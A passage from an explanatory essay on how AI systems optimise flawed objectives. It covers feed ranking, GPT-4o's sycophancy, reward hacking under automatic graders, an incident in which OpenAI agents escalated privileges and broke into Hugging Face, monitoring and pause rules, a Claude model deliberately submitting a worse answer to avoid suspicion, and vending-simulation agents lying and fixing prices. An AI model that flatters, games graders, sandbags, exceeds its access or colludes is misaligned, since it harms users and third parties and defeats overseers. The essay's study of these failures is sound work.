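The null results on attitudes may also have arisen because an experiment that removes an algorithm after years of use could easily miss what it did at the start. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 users of X (formerly Twitter) to use either the algorithmic or the newest-first feed for about seven weeks in 2023. When people who had been using the newest-first feed switched to the algorithm, their opinions moved in a conservative direction. For example, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to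 prioritise issues such as immigration and crime. People who switched the algorithm off showed no comparable change. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, which they keep following after they turn it off. However, switching the algorithm on had no detectable effect on hostility between the parties, the harm that people most often blame on these feeds.

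All of these trials measured how a feed affects people's opinions. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether engagement is a good proxy for what users want, a question closer to the design of the objective. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked each user about every tweet.

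The differences below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers normally vary. Researchers often call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about that side (by 0.17). When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall (by 0.06) but lower for political tweets (by 0.18).

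So engagement was a passable proxy for what users wanted in general, but a poor one for politics. The study is limited because it captured single moments, not months of use, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users as a whole.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the same tweets by what each user said they wanted. The new list was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side. It was about as hostile towards the reader's opponents as before. A company that ranked by users' stated wishes instead of engagement would have a better proxy for satisfaction, but it could still flatter people by showing them attacks on their opponents.

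More recent trials suggest that companies could reduce the harm without making their feeds much less enjoyable. William Brady and colleagues built three feeds for 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky and ran them for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that the engagement-based feed showed people about 37% more moral outrage and political content than a newest-first feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. The engagement-based feed had no significant effect on what people posted, liked or shared themselves. A third feed reduced the influence of the most extreme users, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based feed did.

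*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people for six months, across three platforms at once. It found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news, but concluded that a platform could improve some social outcomes without losing engagement. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, by the same team, argues that the benefits would grow if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because politicians and journalists would then adapt to it.

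Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) metric measured these interactions badly, but that doesn't make it a disaster. There is now strong evidence that engagement ranking favours angry and hostile posts, but only weak evidence that it has made people much more polarised. Several good experiments have looked for that effect without finding it.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

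In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, but it also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI published two accounts of the mistake. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more detailed and explains that OpenAI uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which together rate each answer. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, for example, and others measure whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

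That seems sensible, because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weights can do this. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs count for 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate how a company could train a model to flatter users without anyone deciding to. OpenAI's published guidelines for the model explicitly discouraged sycophancy, so ChatGPT's sycophancy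 was a clear case of outer misalignment.

OpenAI had three chances to catch the fault before the release:

- Its standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. None of the tests it used to approve a release tracked sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.
- It gave the model to a small number of users and compared their responses with those of other users, a method called an A/B test. The users seemed to like it.
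- Expert staff tried the model by hand. Some said that it "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem.

The A/B test was less independent than it looks, because it partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI had just used to train the model. A model that has learned to get thumbs-up clicks by flattering people should do well on such a test. Of the three checks, only the hands-on testing revealed a problem, and those testers were reporting an impression, while the other two checks produced figures.

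OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It released the update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday staff could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night they changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

The company then committed to treating behavioural problems, including deception and personality issues, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It began adding tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an early trial for some volunteers. It also said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

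Long-term satisfaction is probably a better proxy than a click, but it takes longer to measure, and a person can be satisfied for months with a chatbot that harms them. Facebook made a similar improvement in 2018, when it began optimising for meaningful interaction instead of passive viewing. Blocking a release because of a tester's judgement is the more promising reform because it doesn't depend on finding the right metric. How well it works will depend on whether managers still listen to testers when a delay is expensive.

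### What the lawsuits allege

Both accounts come from OpenAI and describe an honest mistake that lasted a few days. Plaintiffs in several lawsuits dispute this. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a private suit about a man who nearly died, alleges that the company built GPT-4o "to maximize engagement" while racing to dominate the market. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 (Florida Attorney General's *Complaint*, 2026).

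A *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, cited in PPC Land's report on Florida's case, found that the chatbot said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". This suggests flattery, but "yes" is often the right answer, so measuring flattery would require knowing how often the chatbot agreed when it should have disagreed.

On 14 October 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI. They allege that it designed ChatGPT to be too agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it (People's Daily Online, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). They also allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions and gives dangerous medical advice. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT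 hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break, though it accepted that no system can be perfect. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that OpenAI had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. OpenAI also said that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information or other productive purposes. These figures are some evidence that ChatGPT doesn't hook the typical teenager, but they are little evidence about the small number of very heavy users, who are most likely to have come to harm.

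The states' allegation, if true, would change how we classify the case. If OpenAI wanted agreeable answers only when they were correct, the thumbs signal was a bad proxy for that goal, and the company got a result it would have rejected. But if it wanted long conversations and built a model that produced them, it specified its objective quite well, and the harm fell on other people.

Facebook's case is ambiguous in the same way. MSI failed at the purpose Zuckerberg had announced, but it did slow the decline in comments, which was the purpose his staff discussed in private. Whether a company has a badly specified objective can depend on which of its purposes one takes to be the real one. (A company can itself behave like a maximiser, whatever its software does.)

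### Why the faults got through

Both companies were optimising a metric with an obvious connection to growth. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin point out in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* that Facebook's parent earned nearly all of its $86 billion in revenue in 2020 from advertising and has warned investors that lower engagement could seriously harm its business. OpenAI earns nothing directly from a thumbs-up, but people who like a product tend to come back to it.

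The benefits also showed up much sooner than the harm. A company can learn from an A/B test within days or weeks whether people are clicking more. Facebook took until 2019 to confirm that angry reactions were associated with misinformation, and researchers are still arguing about how its feed affected politics. Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety and social media addiction only in August 2026. That settlement wasn't about the 2018 formula, but it suggests how long a company can benefit from an engaging product before it pays for the damage.

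At both companies, the staff who saw a problem could advise but not decide. OpenAI's testers had only a feeling that something was off, and better evidence would have helped them. Facebook's integrity team already had data, a diagnosis and a tested remedy, but could not act on them without the approval of a chief executive who wanted to protect the "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) metric.

The most important difference is that OpenAI withdrew its update within days of understanding the fault, while Facebook adjusted its formula over about three years. This fits the view of critics who think owners will correct a misbehaving system unless they profit from it. But OpenAI's fault was also easier to deal with, because users could notice the flattery in their own conversations and the previous model was ready to use. At Facebook, no single user could see that political parties across Europe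 were becoming more negative, and by the time the company's researchers noticed, publishers had built their work around the ranking.

The two systems also differed in how they maximised and what they could do. Facebook's ranking system searched for the highest-scoring posts each time someone opened the feed, but it could only put existing posts in order. GPT-4o could write anything to anyone, including people in a crisis, but it did not optimise for user ratings as it wrote. Training had given it a tendency to please people, which persisted when there was no reward. Laboratories now do much of this training with automatic graders instead of users, but they still face the problem of choosing what to reward.

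Neither system could stop its owner from changing it. Facebook's engineers could easily have set the weight on anger to zero in 2017, when a member of staff first raised the problem.

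## Laboratories that train models with automatic graders

A grader is the program, model or person that scores a system's output during training or testing. ChatGPT's users acted as graders when OpenAI trained it on their thumbs-up clicks. Most users can't tell whether a proof is valid or code is secure, so laboratories now do much of their training with automatic graders, which can score millions of attempts that nobody reads. A model gains little by flattering a program that checks its answers, but the program may have gaps, and capable models are good at finding them.

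### How a wrong score becomes a habit

Reinforcement learning with a grader repeats four steps:

1. The laboratory gives the model a task, such as repairing a faulty program.
2. The model attempts the task many times. The attempts differ because there is some randomness in how it writes.
3. The grader scores each attempt. For example, it might run the repaired program on ten test inputs and give 1 point if all ten outputs are right, and 0 otherwise.
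4. An update slightly changes the model's internal numbers, so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

The laboratory wants a program that works, but the grader only tests it on ten inputs. The model can score 1 by repairing the program or by writing code that recognises those inputs and prints the expected answers. The training update depends only on the score, so it reinforces whichever method the model used. The second method is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

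Cheating spreads quickly in training if it passes the grader more often than honest work does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model cheats on 5% of its attempts at some hard tasks, and that 80% of cheats pass but only 10% of honest attempts do. In a simple kind of training, the model learns to imitate the attempts that passed. Out of 100 attempts, an average of 4 cheats and 9.5 honest attempts pass, so about 30% of what the model imitates is cheating. Each round multiplies the odds of cheating by 0.8/0.1, or 8, so the share rises to 77% after a second round and 96% after a third.

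Real training changes a model more gradually, and the model also gets better at honest work. If honest attempts passed as often as cheating ones, at 80%, cheating would stay at 5%. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks the model can barely do, where it may have only cheating attempts to imitate because no honest attempt passes.

### A minus sign at OpenAI

In 2019, OpenAI researchers gave a model almost the exact opposite of the objective they intended. They were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue text in a positive tone. People compared the continuations, and a second model, called a reward model, learned to predict their judgements and served as the grader. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes the project and several things that went wrong.

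The score for each continuation was roughly

*r* − *βd*

where *r* is the reward model's rating, *d* measures how far the model has drifted from its original way of writing, and *β* sets how much the drift costs. The penalty keeps the text readable.

While reorganising the code, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the whole score would usually produce gibberish, because the model would then gain by drifting. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The two errors cancelled out for the penalty and left only the rating reversed, so the model was maximising

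−(*r* + *βd*) = −*r* − *βd*

Training pushed the model towards the worst-rated text it could write in natural language. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the opening was innocent.

The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggested letting any labeller halt a training run that was going wrong, much as Toyota workers can pull a cord to stop the assembly line. Without a way to halt the run, a labeller who conscientiously gave the explicit text a low rating could only have made the model's target clearer.

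The researchers were not careless by the standards of their field, and they were studying how models learn from human judgement partly because they thought it mattered for safety. Their mistake did little harm because GPT-2 was weak and the problem with its output was obvious once somebody looked.

The same project had a less obvious fault, which came from its human graders. OpenAI used labellers supplied by Scale, a data-labelling company, to train a model to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. The labellers preferred its summaries to ones written by people 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit. But the model was mostly copying, with whole sentences from the original making up 98% of its news summaries and 71% of its Reddit ones.

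Copying does have an advantage, because a sentence copied from an article is usually still true. The researchers checked 30 news summaries from this model and found 29 accurate, compared with 19 from a model that had learned from human-written summaries. They suspected that the labellers were mainly checking for copying because it is quick to check. The labellers' instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy and repetition, but did not tell them to penalise copying. OpenAI often discovered bad labelling only after the model had finished training on it.

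### Tasks that nobody can do properly

Laboratories now train models on far more tasks than one team could write and check by hand. Their own staff write some, outside companies supply others, and models produce and grade many more. Most public evidence about the quality of these tasks and their grading comes from mistakes that a laboratory later explained.

OpenAI says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that it tries to repair faulty training tasks, but that unstable infrastructure, subtle set-up errors and the scale of its training make it difficult to ensure that a model can solve every task in the intended way. In one task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make the post show a particular time, but the site had no control for setting the time. The agent explored the machine it was running on, gave itself more privileges, changed the time directly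 and received a reward.

Another agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, though it could test inputs and compare the outputs. It used a flaw in the testing set-up to get the original and copied it exactly. In its written reasoning, the agent briefly considered whether this was allowed, then concluded, "We just need solve. Fine." The grader gave it a high score because the copy did everything the original did.

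A person reviewing either attempt would probably have objected, but neither grader was designed to check how the agent reached its result. Using a model as the grader can help because it can read the agent's steps as well as the final answer, but OpenAI lists persuading such graders as a known kind of reward hacking. It also notes that an ingenious shortcut is sometimes what people want from an intelligent agent. A grader that penalised every unexpected method would train a less useful model.

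### Learning to aim at the grader

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking, a kind of cheating that requires no notion of a grader, from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would score well and acts on that. OpenAI's boat-racing program hacked its reward without any concept of reward. A coding model might instead seek reward without hacking it, if it notices that it could fake a test result and refrains only because a grader would probably catch it. In that case it behaves just like an honest model.

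This makes reward-seeking hard to measure. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, got round the problem by changing what a model believed about its grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run, which aimed only at raising its abilities and included no safety training. The main experiment went as follows:

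1. They made two copies of the same version.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents about how its grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other copy got documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that forced a choice between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the work.

An early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from late in the run, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 percentage points to 78.

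The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. So the documents about a grader that rewards finishing changed very little, and nearly all of the effect came from the documents about a grader that rewards honesty. The model could behave honestly, and mostly did when it expected honesty to be rewarded.

Højmark and colleagues also tested preferences unrelated to ethics, such as a preference for one of two equivalent ways to write a loop. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users or leadership. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and leadership, the results changed comparatively little over the run. This makes it less likely that later versions were simply more responsive to documents of any kind.

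A separate test used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The documents shifted the ordinary model's behaviour towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average. The shift was 86 points for a version that other researchers had deliberately trained to hack rewards.

There is also evidence that cheating can lead to other misbehaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite a November 2025 Anthropic study in which training on open reward hacking made a model more likely to misbehave in situations unlike its training. Developers can partly remedy this by telling the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable, so that it doesn't learn to disobey, but it can still pick up unwanted habits.

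This evidence does not show that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seeking. The o3 versions lacked the safety training that a laboratory would normally add before release, and the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. This was a small replication by one person taking a course, but the difference may be real because Olmo's developers had far less computing power than OpenAI.

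Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the causes of bad traits. Højmark and colleagues expect further training to increase reward-seeking, because it scores well on many kinds of task. Working out what the grader will check could help with nearly all graded tasks, whereas knowing how to sort a list helps with only some programming tasks. If they are right, the laboratories that train on the widest range of tasks, which are also building the most capable general agents, could be the most likely to produce reward-seeking models.

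### What OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to a benchmark. OpenAI at first treated this mainly as a security problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* instead attributes the break-in to the models turning to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

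The benchmark's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to take part in the incident.

OpenAI blamed its training for some of this. It reviewed the records and found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents in training had increasingly learned to probe their surroundings when the proper tools were missing or broken, and that some received rewards for it. OpenAI also thinks that training agents to work in teams taught some of them to cooperate through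 channels it hadn't intended.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes three failures in the company's working practices:

- It did not apply all the safeguards from its products to internal tests. In a test it designed afterwards, the instructions and software that normally surround ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.
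- It already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.
- One of its teams had seen some of the warning signs in late May. The people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know about them or did not see what they meant.

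OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in August its largest planned run was still on hold. It is adding graders that score how an agent completed a task and reward it for stopping when a task is broken. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, a rule similar to the cord for stopping training that OpenAI researchers wanted in 2019.

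In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes parts of this plan but thinks OpenAI is wrong to treat the problem as mostly prosaic. The company's technical report calls the incident an outlier that needed a rare combination of events. That combination may well have been rare, but cheating had been increasing for some time in ordinary training, so a different combination could presumably have led to a different incident.

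### Early maximisers or inconsistent assistants?

*The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, interprets the episode as a textbook case of the old worry about paperclip maximisers. Early language models only predicted text and hardly had goals. Companies then wanted agents that could complete long tasks, so they added training that rewarded success. According to the essay, this training would give models goals based on success, including gaining abilities that make success more likely in general.

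The best evidence for this view is that some agents kept working for days after they had the answers. They had read the benchmark's published description and inferred that its grader would also check whether they had used the intended method, and they were trying to pass that check. But OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check, so the extra work added nothing to their scores.

Those agents could earn only a fixed score for their answers, but each further step seemed to make that score a little more certain, as with Mickey's broom.

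The cheating extended beyond one benchmark. METR, an organisation that measures how long AI models can work unaided, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. Fortune (2026) reports that the model tried to cheat so often that METR could not confidently assess its real abilities.

The other interpretation is that these models are general assistants that have learned to cheat in some circumstances but not others. Some agents did things that an agent devoted to its score would have had no reason to do. Several saw what the rest were doing, called it unethical and refused to join in. One took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Another proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access and invited objections, and the idea was rejected in reply.

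The agents that did take part were also strangely easy to distract. Some stopped working on their own tasks to collect things that might be useful to the group. One doubted whether to attack an outside company until another agent told it to go ahead. These agents changed their goals because of a message from an agent they didn't know, which Bostrom's superintelligence would not do.

Bronson Schoen, who worked on the study with Højmark, thinks the cases where agents did not behave like simple reward-seekers may be the most important to understand. The o3 versions in that study had almost certainly never trained in teams, but newer models presumably have. A model that learned to help its teammates might keep helping them when they misbehave.

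The hundredfold effect of ChatGPT's normal instructions and software is ambiguous evidence for the milder interpretation. A decent assistant would behave better if the limits were explained clearly, but so would a reward-seeker if the instructions led it to expect its grader to penalise breaking them. The late version of o3 kept most of its promises for the second reason. The refusals are more convincing evidence because the agents that refused gave up a chance of a higher score.

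OpenAI has also found that good behaviour can spread through training much as cheating does. When it added a small amount of training on beneficial traits to an otherwise standard mixture, the model also behaved better in situations the added training did not cover. This suggests that the method that teaches models to cheat can also make them more trustworthy if the graders reward the right behaviour.

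On balance, "inconsistent assistants" describes the present models better. A true maximiser would not have refused so often or abandoned its own task so readily. But training pushes models towards maximising, particularly when tasks are hard and graders check only results. Inconsistency is also not much protection when a laboratory runs thousands of agents. If 99% of 1,000 agents refuse to do something harmful, ten do not, and in July the agents shared what they found.

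### Why careful laboratories still have this problem

OpenAI could have avoided some of its mistakes by running its monitors on the tests and passing on the warnings from May. But a laboratory that did both would probably still train models that sometimes cheat.

A model can learn to exploit even rare grader flaws, partly because training involves so many attempts. Suppose a laboratory writes 100,000 tasks and gets 99.9% of the graders right, leaving 100 faulty ones. If the model attempts each task 1,000 times and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw each time, it will find about 63 of the 100 flaws at least once. Each time it finds one, the training update makes similar attempts more likely. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI similarly reports that it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed and that some still get through.

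A grader can also become faulty as models improve, even if nobody changes it. A weak model can't exploit an unknown flaw in the software that runs a test, so the test measures what its designers intended, but a stronger model may be able to exploit the flaw and be rewarded for it. OpenAI reports that reward hacks have become more complex as its models have become more capable. Smaller builders have less of this problem because their models are not good enough to find such flaws.

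Developers also have difficulty telling whether a fix has worked. Cotra warned that penalising a model for cheating may only teach it what people check for. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker which correctly predicts how it will be graded will score just as well as a model with the goals its developers intended, so training does not penalise it. Safety tests have the same weakness because they are also graded.

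Other leading developers have seen similar behaviour. Højmark and colleagues describe early training versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 that speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers accordingly. In another case, Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

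Yudkowsky and Soares would expect the same faults at several careful companies, because they blame the training method. But the goals in these cases are much less alien than the molecular squiggles they warn about, since a model that aims at its grader's approval has learned something very close to what the training rewarded. A better grader would help if the current one rewards cheating, which is outer misalignment. If the model has instead learned to pursue the grader's approval for its own sake, the misalignment is inner, and a better grader may only hide it until the model works without a grader or with one it can deceive.

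Many businesses that build their own agents on a rented model are in that situation. They may also replace the instructions and surrounding software that limited those habits at the laboratory, often with a few sentences about what they want the agent to achieve.

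## Businesses that tell an AI agent to maximise profit

Developers who rent out AI models usually try to make them helpful, honest and law-abiding. If a business's instructions to its agent cover only money, the agent has to infer from its training what else the owner cares about.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, tells an agent running a simulated vending machine to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance after one year.

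### One sentence and a simulated year

The original benchmark, described in Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), tested whether a model could keep doing simple tasks for a long time without losing track of what it was doing, and models often couldn't. In the current, harder version, some suppliers try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

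The agent starts with $500. It finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to TechFeed. The score is the money left at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

A bank balance is convenient for comparing models, but it poorly describes what a shopkeeper wants. Paying a $3.50 refund lowers the score unless it prevents a loss at least that large before the year ends. On the last day it can't, so the highest-scoring policy is to refuse every refund. The score also gives the agent no reason to keep a supplier's trust on that day, or to avoid a fine that would arrive in January. A real owner who gave the same instruction would probably assume that the shop should still have customers next year and that nobody should go to prison.

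Telling a language model to maximise profit gives it an open-ended task but doesn't make it a strict maximiser. How hard the agent pursues profit and what it refuses to do depend on the model.

### What the agents did with it

In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $8,017, compared with the previous best of $5,478. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly* quotes Andon Labs' explanation, which is mostly that the model negotiated well, set sensible prices and checked its own notes to see which suppliers had been reliable.

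It also cheated. It told one supplier that other distributors were offering crisps at $0.50 to $0.80 a packet, quotes that Inc. reports were invented. It agreed to give customers refunds and then backed out, as TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes. Andon Labs also runs a contest called the Arena, in which several agents have machines at the same location and can email one another. Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel there and sent rivals who asked for help to expensive suppliers.

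The later Claude models Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview behaved much like Opus 4.6, but Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often and showed none of the other deception. Opus 4.8 also ran its business badly. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, and it often left its vending machine mostly empty.

Then the trend reversed. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing quote and planned to make a rival depend on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

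These results don't strongly support the conclusion that honesty reduces profit. Fable 5 finished last in its Arena contest, behind Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 never accepted an offer to fix prices. Opus 4.8 seems to have lost money because it was gullible and disorganised, not because it was scrupulous.

In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 set a record of $11,182 running a machine by itself. A separate Arena round that month was closer. GPT-5.6 Sol won with about $7,400, Opus 5 had about $7,000, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had about $3,200. (Several news reports ran the two results together, which made it look as if Opus 5 had beaten its rivals by cheating them.)

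Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of Sol's opening move. All three agents were paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol charged $2.14. Customers in the Arena almost always buy the cheapest option, so undercutting by a cent can greatly increase profit. As an invented example, suppose 300 people want a drink each day. If the three agents share them equally at $2.15, each makes 100 × $0.65, or $65 a day. An agent that charges a cent less makes up to 300 × $0.64, or $192 a day, until the others notice.

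Opus 5 came second in that round. It broke eleven agreements, while Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

### The wording and the game

A model might reasonably read "whatever it takes" as permission to bluff, as a person would if they heard it at the start of a board game. If so, the benchmark mostly measures how literally a model takes the phrase.

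The wording can't be the whole explanation, though, because models respond to the task differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, turned down collusion and wrote that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains. GPT-5.5 joined none of the cartels it was invited to. To measure the wording's effect, researchers would have to give the same model two versions of the instruction, one of them asking for a decent profit by lawful means, and compare the results.

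The nearest thing to such a comparison is a real shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reproduces the agent's milder instruction to "generate profits" by stocking popular products. That agent had the opposite problem and lost money, partly because staff talked it into discounts. But Sonnet 3.7 was also a much weaker model, so the wording may have had little to do with the loss.

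The other excuse is that nobody gets hurt in a simulation. Manthorpe (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in one. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Sources conflict on whether the models in the July round knew they were in a simulation. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* says they did, while Vending Times says this is unclear.

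Awareness of the simulation probably explains some of Fable 5's conduct, but it doesn't easily explain what the model refused to do. Fable 5 would lie and collude but would not commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to, although defrauding a simulated insurer would be as harmless as lying to simulated customers. In one run it wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it under the name of market stabilisation. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids what is easy to detect rather than what is most harmful. That would match the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues found in training, though a few runs of one benchmark are weak evidence for it.

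Opus 4.8's behaviour gives some further reason to suspect this. Andon Labs found that when the model declined to collude, it seemed to be worried about punishment. Such an agent would behave well for as long as it expected to be caught if it misbehaved.

For a business, it hardly matters which excuse is correct unless the agent can reliably tell a simulation from a real shop. That is hard for an agent that sees only emails and a bank balance, since a real customer's complaint looks much like a simulated one.

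### Models trained on what customers choose

Andon Labs gives a finished model an instruction. A business can also go a step further and train the model on its own sales, which makes the business a developer in a small way. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tried this with two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, on three tasks: selling products, campaigning for candidates and writing social media posts about the news. For the sales task, the training worked like this:

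1. The model read a real product description and wrote two sales pitches for it, under an instruction to stay truthful.
2. Twenty simulated customers, each played by another model with its own biography, read both pitches, explained their thoughts and chose one.
3. Training made the model more likely to write pitches like the winner. In the version below, it also learned to predict the customers' thoughts.

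El and Zou then tested each trained model against its earlier version and used GPT-4o to check the messages for false or misleading claims.

| Task | Model | Contests won against its earlier self | False claims before training | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
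| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

The clearest result came from Qwen on social media, where the share of posts with false claims nearly tripled. In one case, the source article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model changed the figure to 80. In the sales task, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description never mentioned the material.

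Other rows provide weaker evidence than they appear to. GPT-4o checked each set of messages three times. For Llama's sales pitches, two of the three checks found the same rate of false claims before and after training. Qwen became less accurate in sales without selling noticeably more, and Llama became more accurate on social media while gaining readers. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described by age, income and education instead of a biography, false claims still rose on average in sales, but not in elections.

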